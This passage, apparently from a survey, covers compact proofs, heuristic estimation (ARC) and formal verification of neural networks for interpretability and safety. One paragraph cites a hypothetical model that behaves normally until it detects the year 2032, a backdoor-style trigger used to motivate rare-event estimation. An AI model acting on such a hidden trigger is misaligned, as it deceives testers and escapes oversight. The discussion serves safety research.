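Parts of the existing proofs come from automatic procedures, such as the search for gaps in Max-of-K and the clustering in the group proofs. A program could in principle find all the helpful objects in a proof, and the bound would be valid even if nobody understood them.

Gross sees this as part of the appeal. He told Filan that if an automated interpretability system produced a proof, its length and tightness would show how deeply the system understood the network. People would benefit only if they could read the proof or if, as he suggested, another automated process could translate it back into intuition. Used this way, a short proof shows that the network has a regularity and that the proof exploits it, but not that anyone understands the network.

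A proof that is quick to check may be long to read. Gross stressed that a compact proof compresses the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. A crosscoder can be larger than the network it describes and still shorten this record, because only a few of its features are active on any one input. Conversely, "it outputs the largest number" is a very short description of a perfect Max-of-K network, but it doesn't explain how the weights produce that output.

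*Evaluating Explanations* lists three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that can generate it. It notes that different measures can rank explanations differently. Checking time is another measure, and in the simplest case it gives a different ranking from description length. The brute-force program is only a few lines long but the slowest to run, while the subcubic program is much longer and far faster. The paper, which shares an author with the work on group proofs, lists a clear definition of simplicity as an open problem.

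### Grading the field

When Filan asked how well mechanistic interpretability has done by this standard, Gross replied that, taken literally, it makes current work look "horrible", because that work improves only slightly on brute force for long proofs and gives slightly more than nothing for short ones. He didn't think this was a fair verdict, because proofs require something most researchers aren't attempting. One can explain how a person grows by describing the processes of growth, but proving that a particular person will grow also requires showing that no molecule in their body acts like a poison. Similarly, a correct explanation of a network may score badly because nobody has proved that the rest of the network doesn't interfere with the behavior it explains.

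Filan proposed grading an interpretation numerically by plotting bound against proof length and comparing the area the interpretation gains over the brute-force baseline with the area still above its curve. Gross objected that no proof may be able to capture a large part of the remaining area. He said the right comparison would be with the best possible proof of each length, which nobody knows. For Max-of-K, he guessed that the existing proofs capture a significant share of the area, but he said he had not calculated it.

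### What researchers learned from the proofs

Gross and colleagues state that their Max-of-K proofs "did not lead to qualitatively novel insights", though they did extract some smaller facts. For example, replacing every row of the direct-path table with the average row hardly changes the bound, so the direct path can't depend much on the query token. A plot of the table had already shown this. They also propose comparing proof strategies to find where a network has structure. If subtracting an average before taking the worst case tightens the bound, the supposedly random remainder still contains a shared pattern.

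The group networks better support the claim that compact proofs provide understanding, because failed bounds flagged networks that did not fit the explanation. However, the bounds did not show how those networks differed, which was found by inspecting the weights.

### Checking each step instead

A good bound doesn't establish that every step of an interpretation is right, and the cubic proof gets one while using very little interpretation. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, check the steps directly. They require the interpretation to be a program with as many steps as the network, along with functions that translate the network's internal values into the program's symbols and back. The first of their four main axioms compares the two after each step i:

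Pr[ translated network state after step i = program state after step i ] ≥ 1 − ε

The second axiom compares each step on its own, starting from the network's actual state. The third replaces the first i steps with the program's version, and the fourth replaces a single step. Both require the network's final answer to stay the same with probability at least 1 − ε.

Errors in single steps can add up, so checking each step separately is not enough. If each of twenty steps were wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on every input. Compact proofs also have to allow for this accumulation, but Palumbo and colleagues can measure it by running the combined steps on a sample of inputs and then calculating a confidence interval for ε. The method takes little compute, and it worked both for the known interpretation of a modular addition network and for a new interpretation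 of a transformer that decides whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. However, the sample can miss rare failures.

The axioms contain no counterpart to proof length. An analyst can't submit a copy of the network as its own interpretation because people must be able to interpret the program, a requirement that Palumbo and colleagues consider subjective and hard to formalize.

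## Why worst-case bounds loosen, and estimates that drop the worst case

Palumbo and colleagues can measure how far errors accumulate on a sample of inputs, but a compact proof has to bound the accumulation on every input. It therefore assumes that the errors reinforce one another as much as possible. In real networks the errors mostly cancel, so this assumption removes much of the accuracy that the proof could otherwise certify.

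### Four small remainders

The attention table of the Max-of-K networks is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues split each matrix into one or two simple leading pieces and a leftover. Multiplying these out gives 36 products, 35 of which take little compute because they contain at least one simple piece. The last, the product of the four leftovers, has no known pattern, and Gross and colleagues call this kind of remainder structureless.

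The remainder is also small. In the most closely examined network, two entries in the same row never differ by more than 1.85, which changes the attention scores by about a quarter of the step between neighboring numbers. Gross told Filan that replacing the whole table by its leading piece probably improves the network. But to find the figure of 1.85, someone has to multiply the four matrices together, which is the work that the shorter proofs try to avoid. Cheaper methods guarantee much less:

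| How the proof limits the remainder | Growth of cost | Limit | In steps between neighboring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | v²d | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff trick, applied once | vd² | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | vd² | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Largest singular values of the four leftovers | vd² | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick, applied repeatedly | vd | 97 | 14 |
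| Frobenius norms of the four leftovers | vd | 2,732 | 396 |

With a limit of 6 steps, the program cannot rule out that a number six below the maximum gets as much attention as the maximum. A limit of 396 steps rules out nothing, because there are only 64 numbers.

The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For the four leftovers these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so together they can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most about 30. The true maximum is 7.6. To reach 30, each matrix would have to send the direction it stretches most exactly onto the direction the next one stretches most. Suppose one matrix multiplies the east–west part of a vector by 4 and leaves the north–south part alone, and the next does the reverse. Together they lengthen every vector by exactly 4, but multiplying their largest singular values gives a bound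 of 16. With four such matrices, alternating between the two kinds, the true factor is 16 and the bound is 256.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A program can compute it by reading each entry once, but it combines the stretching in all directions. The four norms multiply to 1,932, while the norm of the actual product is only about 12. (Multiplying by √2 turns these stretching factors and norms into the limits in the table.)

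These losses lower the accuracy that the theorem guarantees. For this network, a proof that saves computation on both the attention table and the direct path certifies an accuracy of 0.635 with the limit of 5.67, and 0.293 with the limit of 97.

Gross told Filan that simply multiplying the matrices isn't so bad, even for large networks. But when nonlinear steps lie between the matrices, the proof has to cover all the ways those steps might interact, which ends up taking as much work as running the network on every input. The crosscoder proofs for small language models became vacuous in this way once they covered more than one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short description of why the errors don't compound. In his slides, Gross asks whether anyone even wants an explanation of such noise.

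### What complexity theory rules out

Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with clumsy inequalities. If x and y are 0 or 1, a ReLU network can carry out logic:

NOT x = 1 − x

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

A network can therefore encode any logical formula at a size proportional to the formula's length, and some input makes the network output 1 exactly when the formula can be true. Deciding whether a formula can be true is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

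Computing exact accuracy is harder still. If the right answer is always 1, the network's accuracy is the share of inputs that make the formula true, so computing it means counting the formula's solutions. This is at least as hard as every problem in NP, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether a solution exists.

It follows that no certificate program can be fast on every network and always return the exact accuracy, unless P = NP. Allowing more time to find a proof doesn't remove this obstacle, because a short proof may not exist. An input on which a network fails is a short proof of the failure. But if every network without failures had a short proof of that fact, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists also doubt.

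These results concern the hardest networks of a given size, and a trained network may be much easier. In the idealized group networks, the right answer leads by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, so checking one input is enough. The results also don't rule out approximation. Random sampling can estimate a network's accuracy to within a percentage point or two, however complicated the network is. But it can't distinguish a formula with no solutions from one with a single solution among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so the hardness matters most when very rare failures are a concern.

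### ARC's case against proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, funded the Max-of-K project but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which appeared alongside the Max-of-K paper, explains why. A proof has to account for every way parts of a network could interact, even when the interaction is incidental to the behavior in question. Each possible interaction adds an error term, which loosens the bound.

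ARC gives the example of a vision network in which a curve-detecting neuron feeds a second curve detector in a later layer. The weights between them look as expected, but to guarantee anything about the second neuron, a proof would also have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers routinely assume that no such neuron exists unless one is found.

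Mathematicians face the same problem, because a lack of structure is hard to prove. Nearly everyone believes that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture either, which is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, eventually leads to 1 from any positive integer. Natural generalizations of the conjecture are undecidable. Cryptographic hash functions are designed so that their outputs look random, but nobody knows how to prove that they do.

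Gross told Filan that he had not yet met "a fundamental total obstacle" to scaling proofs up. He is advising projects that train networks further to suppress noise that does nothing. Other noise comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere, so it can't just be removed. For this he suggests derandomization, which replaces something that happens to work on average with something that works systematically. For example, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for 10,000 vectors takes about 50 million comparisons. Choosing the vectors by a rule instead can guarantee a limit on how much they overlap.

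Both remedies change the network to make it provable, so the theorem would be about the changed network, not the original. That may be acceptable for a developer who controls the training, but it doesn't answer ARC's point about networks as they are.

### The presumption of independence

ARC proposes to assume a lack of structure instead of proving it. A heuristic estimate is a best guess that accounts for whatever structure someone has pointed out and treats everything else as random. In particular, it treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they aren't. ARC tried to formalize this principle in its 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. For example, the estimate for the fraction of π's digits that are zero is one tenth. Unlike a theorem, this estimate would change if somebody found a pattern in the digits. ARC hopes to make such estimates reliable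 by searching thoroughly for structure.

The product of the four leftovers shows how much this can gain. If the entries of two matrices are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, most of the terms in each entry of the product cancel. The Frobenius norm of the product is then about

‖A‖ · ‖B‖ / √d

where d is the inner dimension, here 32. Three multiplications divide the 1,932 by √32 three times, which gives 10.7. The true norm is about 12. An estimate from four numbers is thus within about 11% of the truth, while the worst-case bound from the same four numbers is too large by a factor of 160.

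Going further is riskier. A norm of 10.7 spread evenly over the table's 4,096 entries makes a typical entry about 0.17. If the entries followed a bell curve, the largest difference within any row would be roughly 1.1. It is actually 1.85, so the leftovers aren't quite as random as they look.

ARC also produced a heuristic estimate of the Max-of-K network's accuracy. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are, but gives no figure in the post. The best of those bounds, apart from brute force, averages 0.953, while the true accuracy is 0.9992.

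An earlier example suggests where the improvement comes from. The cubic proof counted 69 of 432 sequences as failures because each contained an 11 and the network failed on the case with two 11s. An estimator could instead assume that the network fails only on the three sequences that contain two 11s. It would then estimate 429 correct out of 432, while the proof certifies 363.

Gross stressed that his view of such methods is not ARC's. He would prove what he can about the structured parts of a network and use sampling or default assumptions of randomness for the rest. As a simple version, Filan suggested computing a few randomly chosen entries of a large matrix product and, if all of them are small, inferring that the others probably are too. Gross liked the idea and said he was looking for someone to work on it. He had started with proofs because the rules for combining them are settled.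 With random checks, one has to decide whether two paths through the network that share a matrix should also share samples, and work out how that affects the combined guarantee.

### Surprise accounting

Proof length and tightness have no common unit. ARC's measure for heuristic explanations puts both counterparts in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation

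An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise. An explanation has surprise whenever it relies on something being true without giving a reason for it.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs. The inputs feed two trees of seven gates each, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for every input.

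There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without any explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

A first explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes one bit, and the 256 outputs now have a surprise of 256 · log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. The total falls to 107.25 bits.

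Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. For the eight connections at the inputs, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate. For the seven later connections, either both have a NOT gate or neither does. These 15 matches add 15 bits.

Under this pattern, the two halves start from opposite values, and some of this opposition remains after each layer. Suppose a gate in the top half receives a and b, and its counterpart receives NOT a and NOT b. If one is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs always differ. If both are the same type, their outputs differ when a = b and agree otherwise, so on average there is no correlation. With the gate types still treated as random, the correlation shrinks from −1 to −0.5, then to −0.25, and then to −0.125 at the last gate. The chance that both halves output FALSE is therefore ¼ · (1 − 0.125), or 0.21875, and the OR gate outputs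 TRUE with probability 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 91.17 bits, which brings the total to 107.17 bits with the 16 used so far.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Noting this for seven pairs takes 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is then the negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains in the behavior.

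| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Plus pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Plus pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates is barely useful enough by itself to justify including it, although the full explanation depends on it. Someone who kept only observations with a clear immediate benefit might have dropped it.

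The example circuit was built by choosing its top half at random and then copying and negating it, so there should be no further structure to find. ARC generalizes this into a test for when to stop looking for structure. If the total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced the behavior, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By the same standard, a lookup table is a good explanation of memorized facts if no other explanation has lower total surprise.

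The best explanation is also a proof in this case, but it may not be in others. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash, the best available explanation might be that the output is random. Counting the bits in an explanation also involves judgment. ARC counts one bit for the type of the final gate and none for the observation that both halves are trees with the same inputs.

### Matching random sampling

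Surprise is hard to count in a large network, and in 2025 ARC adopted a more practical standard. An estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) connects this goal to rare catastrophes. Suppose that a network causes a disaster only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one disaster. Someone who knows how the conditions combine can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

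Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an average squared error of ε² times the variance of its output. ARC conjectures that for every architecture there is an estimator G that does at least as well in the same time, for any weights θ, if it receives a suitable explanation π that is not much longer than the weights. In symbols,

E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x[M(c, x)] ]

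Here M is the network with weights θ, x is its random input, and c is a second input that represents the question. Without c, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC asks a random question that can't be known in advance.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC doesn't define formally. It means that the estimate has to follow from the structure of the network and not from examples assumed to be typical. Suppose the structure analyzed so far suggests an average output of 0, and G then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate has to be 100/2ⁿ, because no structure found so far connects those inputs to the rest.

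The conjecture rests on the belief that large deviations from chance have reasons. ARC has made one version of this belief precise as the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time but does so only 49% of the time. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then lists the bits that matter, and G checks the combinations one by one. If G has time to check only half of them, it does only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC claims only to match sampling in general.

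ARC first succeeded on problems without trained weights. One was estimating the probability that a random point on a sphere lies on the positive side of each of k random planes through the center. ARC's method processes the planes one at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the condition set by the planes so far. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to counting the solutions of random logical formulas and estimating the permanents of random matrices.

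### Wide networks with random weights

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of untrained ReLU networks over normally distributed inputs, with every weight also drawn from a normal distribution. Their method starts with a description of the input distribution and works out, layer by layer, how the weights transform it, without running any inputs through the network.

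The description consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more orders takes more computation and, in a wide network, gives a better estimate.

For example, a network has two hidden neurons and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and standard normal. The neurons output ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), and the final output is the ReLU of their difference. Each neuron's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If we assume the two neurons' outputs are independent, their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we also treat the difference as normal, the estimated average of the final output is 0.329.

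But both neurons depend on x₁, and their covariance is 0.180. Including it lowers the variance of the difference to 0.322 and the estimate to 0.227. The estimate is still above the true average of 0.178 because the difference is not normally distributed. Both neurons are off on 35% of inputs, where the difference is exactly zero. Fourth-order cumulants measure this kind of departure from normality. In a wide network, each neuron sums hundreds of terms, which makes the distributions much closer to normal.

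Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error ε, their best method needs computation proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width, while sampling needs computation proportional to n²/ε². The proof assumes polynomial activations instead of ReLU, and the error is an average over random weights.

They tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples as the reference. With two hidden layers, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four, about 10 to 100 times. With eight, it was less efficient than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count FLOPs, but in the current code, operations that make up a small share of the FLOPs take most of the running time.

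The advantage is greatest for rare events. With N random samples, an event with a probability below 1/N will usually not occur, and sampling then does worse than always guessing zero. The researchers estimated how often the final value of a four-layer network exceeded a threshold. They compared their method with sampling at N = 5,695, which took a similar number of FLOPs. The method's relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N, or about one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

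Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, uses a hypothetical model to explain why low-probability events matter. The model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so its bad behavior is extremely rare in tests run before then but common afterwards.

Deeper networks remain difficult. In 2026 ARC announced a public contest to improve its estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, expects the best methods to avoid sampling entirely, but sampling and mixed methods may also compete. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey on the contest's forum, says the networks have width 256 and depth 32, four times the depth at which ARC's own method had started to lose. Most of the better entries are undocumented, according to the survey. One participant found that 864 of 1,405 submissions had better scores than his, and hardly any of those came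 with a description of the method.

### AlgZoo

Networks with random weights are the easy case for estimates, because they have no hidden structure to miss. To test how well estimates work on trained networks, ARC released a collection of tiny ones with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of them in detail. All three are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update a small internal state, and their task is to give the position of the second-largest number.

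The smallest network has 10 weights, reads two numbers and is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. An idealized version that ARC built by hand has two neurons, which hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) after the second number, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs in order. Unless the numbers are equal, exactly one neuron is positive, and it identifies the smaller number. In the trained network, the difference between the two logits is instead piecewise linear, with pieces of the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The difference always has the right sign in four of the six regions of the input plane. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong in a thin wedge next to the line x₀ = x₁. The wedge covers about 1/(2π · 2¹¹) of the plane, or one part in 13,000. Estimating the error rate this closely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

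ARC puts the total surprise at 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the regions where the sign is right, and 22 for the two near-equalities. It considers this a full understanding because training plausibly had to select for about that many bits.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries, and believes it more or less understands the network. It also used its analysis to build, by hand, a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

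ARC got stuck on a network with 16 neurons and 432 weights that reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. One neuron approximately holds the largest number before the most recent one. Others take the maximum with one earlier number left out and subtract the most recent number. These values help because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But ARC could describe only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons this way. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC has no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and would regard one as a major breakthrough.

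The Max-of-4 networks have 8,320 weights, about nineteen times as many, yet their certified accuracy is 95%. Max-of-K is easier for a proof, however, because the attention head computes a weighted average, whereas a recurrent network applies ReLU at every step. ARC also sets a harder test, since the cubic proof only has to beat partial brute force. A few thousand random samples would determine the accuracy of a Max-of-4 network far more precisely than the proof does. Given these differences, the 95% result doesn't mean that proofs have overtaken estimates.

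### What an estimate gives up

A certificate program can only err on the low side, whereas an estimate can err on either side, and which one may not be clear from the calculation. In a safety argument, underestimating an error is the harmful mistake, and the rough figure of 1.1 for the largest difference in the attention remainder was 40% too low.

Random sampling is also guaranteed, with high probability, to come close to the true average, whatever the weights are. The theorem of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues covers the average over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for any one network, and it doesn't apply after training. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the result was slightly worse than with ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as the weights move away from random values.

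Someone who relies on an estimate also has to trust the explanation behind it. In the group-network proofs, a false interpretation can only weaken the bound. ARC does not require its estimator to check the explanation, because training might try many candidate weights and keep an unusually unlucky set. A procedure that tracks the training could record this, but couldn't prove it concisely. Checking every such claim would multiply the allowed running time by the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

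The difference matters most if developers train networks to lower the estimated probability of a disaster, as ARC intends. Training would then favor any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that exploit a mistaken assumption of independence and leave the real risk unchanged. Gross wanted proofs partly because an optimizer can't exploit them in this way. ARC proposes to build up the explanation during training, so that it records whatever structure the training selects for. As of 2025, ARC had worked on this for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights, but had not yet solved that case.

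## What has been checked by machine

A computer can check a compact proof, so trusting the proof should not require trusting the explanation behind it, as it would with a heuristic estimate. But "machine-checked" can mean three things. In the weakest sense, a program computed the bound, and people checked the argument that the program is sound. In a stronger sense, a proof assistant checked that argument too. Proof assistants, such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle, are programs that accept a theorem only if every step of its proof follows by fixed rules. In the strongest sense, the proof assistant checked everything from the soundness argument to the program's run on the network's actual weights.

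### Computed bounds, arguments on paper

The compact proofs for Max-of-K, modular addition and group multiplication are machine-checked only in the weakest sense. Each proof consists of a soundness argument and a record of running the certificate program on a network. Gross and colleagues print the soundness arguments but not the records, which their published code can recreate. To estimate the length of the records without writing them out, they ran the code on phantom tensors, which are arrays with a shape but no contents, and added up the operations that real arrays of the same shapes would need.

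Yip and colleagues printed two cases of their modular-addition bound the wrong way round, a mistake that a proof assistant could catch. For a neuron in the exact middle of its rectangle, the printed formula limits the error to zero, which can't be right for a curved function. A reader who knows the intended argument can easily miss this, but Lean would reject it. The code might still contain the same mistake, and only checking the whole chain from formula to code would show whether it does.

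### The rounding gap

Even a flawless soundness argument leaves a gap, because it applies to real numbers, while the network and the certificate program both use floating-point numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven decimal digits, and the computer rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

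Write s for the network's performance and C for the output of the certificate program, with a subscript ℝ for exact arithmetic and F for floating point. The soundness argument proves that C_ℝ ≤ s_ℝ. The run of the program shows that C_F = b. But users depend on s_F, the performance of the network that actually runs. Gross and colleagues identify two missing statements:

|C_ℝ − C_F| < ε

|s_ℝ − s_F| < ε′

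The first limits the effect of rounding on the certificate program, and the second limits its effect on the network. Together with the soundness argument they give

s_F > s_ℝ − ε′ ≥ C_ℝ − ε′ > b − ε − ε′

so the bound survives with a small deduction. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could prove both statements. They point to Coq libraries for floating-point error and to a verified implementation of the exponential function, which softmax would need. They leave the work itself to the future.

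The two terms are slightly awkward to apply to accuracy, because accuracy counts right answers. A rounding error either leaves the count unchanged or changes it by a whole input, and in the certificate program it can change the count by a whole group of inputs. The value of ε′ depends on how many inputs have a lead so small that rounding could reverse it, and finding them one by one would again be brute force. The program could avoid this with a safety margin, counting a group as correct only if its worst-case lead exceeds the largest error that rounding could cause in the program and the network combined.

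The margin could probably be small. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum of 32 products whose absolute values add up to 30 is off by at most about 0.00006. A Max-of-K network chains several such sums and exponentiates some of the results, so its total error could be much larger, but typical leads are several units. A rigorous proof also has to bound the errors in the singular value decomposition, because in floating point the singular vectors are only approximately perpendicular and of length one, and the factors only approximately multiply back to the original matrix.

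The meaning of s_F is itself unclear, since different software may add the same numbers in a different order and get different results. The organizers of the neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, changed their rules in 2026 to deal with this. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly, and the organizers recompute the network's output with fixed software versions. If the output misses the specification by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't overturn another tool's proof. The organizers concede that the verdict in borderline cases depends on the implementation. A theorem about a floating-point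 network would likewise have to specify how the network is run.

### Networks inside a proof assistant

In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) address the stronger senses of "machine-checked" with a framework written in Lean. They are concerned that a trained network usually passes through several file formats before it reaches a verifier, and each conversion can change what it computes. If a conversion changes an attention mask or a padding rule, the resulting certificate may be valid, but for a different network.

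TorchLean uses the same computation graph, an ordered list of basic operations, to run a network and to prove theorems about it. The result of a step such as 2x − 3y can be a real number in a proof, a rounded number in a run, or a range of values in a bound. The shape of each array is part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. George and colleagues also prove, for the supported operations, that backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust the weights in training, computes the correct derivatives.

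The framework accepts results from outside solvers only after checking them against the graph. Checking a result can be much easier than finding it. Suppose a solver reports that no x and y satisfy x ≥ 3, y ≥ 1 and x + 2y ≤ 4. As evidence, it can supply the multipliers 1 and 2 for the first two conditions. Adding x ≥ 3 to twice y ≥ 1 gives x + 2y ≥ 5, which contradicts the third condition. The checker can do this arithmetic without repeating the solver's search. For a ReLU network, the solver may have to split the problem by which neurons are on and supply evidence for every case. Since the problem is NP-complete, the number of cases can become enormous.

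Compact proofs divide the work in the same way, because their length does not include the search for gaps, clusters or matrix factors. The Max-of-4 model has 8,320 weights and its subcubic proof takes about two million operations, so the proof looks small enough for a proof assistant to check in full, although proof assistants calculate far more slowly than ordinary programs.

The verified part of TorchLean does not yet include the fast routines for graphics processors, which George and colleagues explicitly mark as a boundary. They tested the framework on robustness, control and scientific examples, including selected problems in the competition's format. Earlier, Brucker and Stell (2023) built tools for importing networks into Isabelle/HOL and proving properties of them there.

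### Large networks, unchecked verdicts

Ordinary verifiers handle much larger networks than any compact proof does. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which Kaulen and colleagues also list among the networks that teams attempted in 2025. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The 18 questions about VGGNet16 allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers used only two or three layers and replaced the usual normalization step because attention is hard to verify.

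Verification tools can fail even on networks trained to be easy to verify. One benchmark comes from six such image classifiers. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness questions about them and left 2,994 undecided.

The competition also doesn't require proofs that others can check. A tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, an input that the organizers run through the network. A tool that reports that a property holds gets its points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, bases such verdicts on sampling and optimization, and its developer calls them unsound. To discourage mistakes, the organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Some benchmarks exist only to test the tools. One encodes 100 logical formulas, half of which have solutions, as networks,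 and another contains counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

An AI wrote most of vibecheck, the tool in second place. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The AI wrote a verifier, not a certificate about a particular network, so when vibecheck reports that a property holds, users have to trust code that its human developers may not have read closely. If the tool produced a certificate that Lean could check, users would not have to trust that code.

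### Circuits that provably agree with the network

The same verifiers can also test interpretations. Researchers often explain a behavior by a circuit, a part of the network that they believe produces it. To test the circuit, they fix everything outside it at constant values and see whether the output stays the same on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof over a continuous region Z:

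‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where f_G is the network and f_C the circuit with the rest held constant. Existing tools verify one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and ask the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

They also vary the parts outside the circuit. For each of a fixed set of inputs, the verifier lets these parts take any combination of values that they could have on some input in Z, and proves that the circuit's output still stays within δ. This is close to a pessimal ablation, but a pessimal ablation in a compact proof saves computation, while here the verifier has to analyze a network and a copy of its circuit together.

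A circuit that contains the entire network would pass either test, so Hadad and colleagues also want it to be small. They distinguish four standards, which they illustrate with a toy network of six parts:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

The inputs are bits, and ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network combines all six parts with ⊕. Everything except v₁ cancels, so the output is x₂.

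| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows why removing parts one at a time isn't enough. Removing only v₂ changes the output to x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong, but removing both v₂ and v₃ makes it x₂ again. A binary search meets the weakest standard with a number of checks that grows logarithmically with the number of parts. Reaching local minimality can take a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of parts, and each check may be a verification problem that requires a lot of computation.

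A network can have more than one circuit that is provably faithful and contains nothing superfluous. In the toy network, one circuit uses v₁, which reads x₂ directly, and another uses v₂ and v₄ to recover x₂ from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. Both circuits give the right output on every input.

Hadad and colleagues ran their method with α,β-CROWN on the kinds of image networks common in verification research. They report that circuits found by sampling can stop agreeing with the network after even infinitesimal changes to the input, while their own circuits are guaranteed to agree with it over the whole input region.

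### Certified faithfulness in language models

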